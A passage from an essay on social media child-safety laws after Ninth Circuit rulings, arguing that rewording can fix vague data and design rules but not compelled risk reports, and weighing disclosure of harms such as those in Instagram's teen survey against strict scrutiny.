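Supporters of regulation think careful drafting can solve most of the problem. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, by the privacy group EPIC, points out that the provisions blocked in March 2026 failed only because they were vague, so legislators can rewrite them. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, likewise reads the court's recent rulings as a guide for new laws. Both are right about rules on data and design, but rewording would not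 save the risk-report requirement, which failed because it compelled opinions.

Supporters can also argue that disclosure serves free speech, since parents and voters can't debate a harm that only the company can see. This argument is strongest for harms that don't depend on anyone's ideas. Instagram's survey asked teenagers about unwanted sexual advances, and a state could require that question without judging the content of any post. The same survey asked whether they had seen content that made them feel worse about themselves. If a state required that question, it would be asking about lawful posts, so a company would have a much better chance of persuading a judge to apply strict scrutiny.
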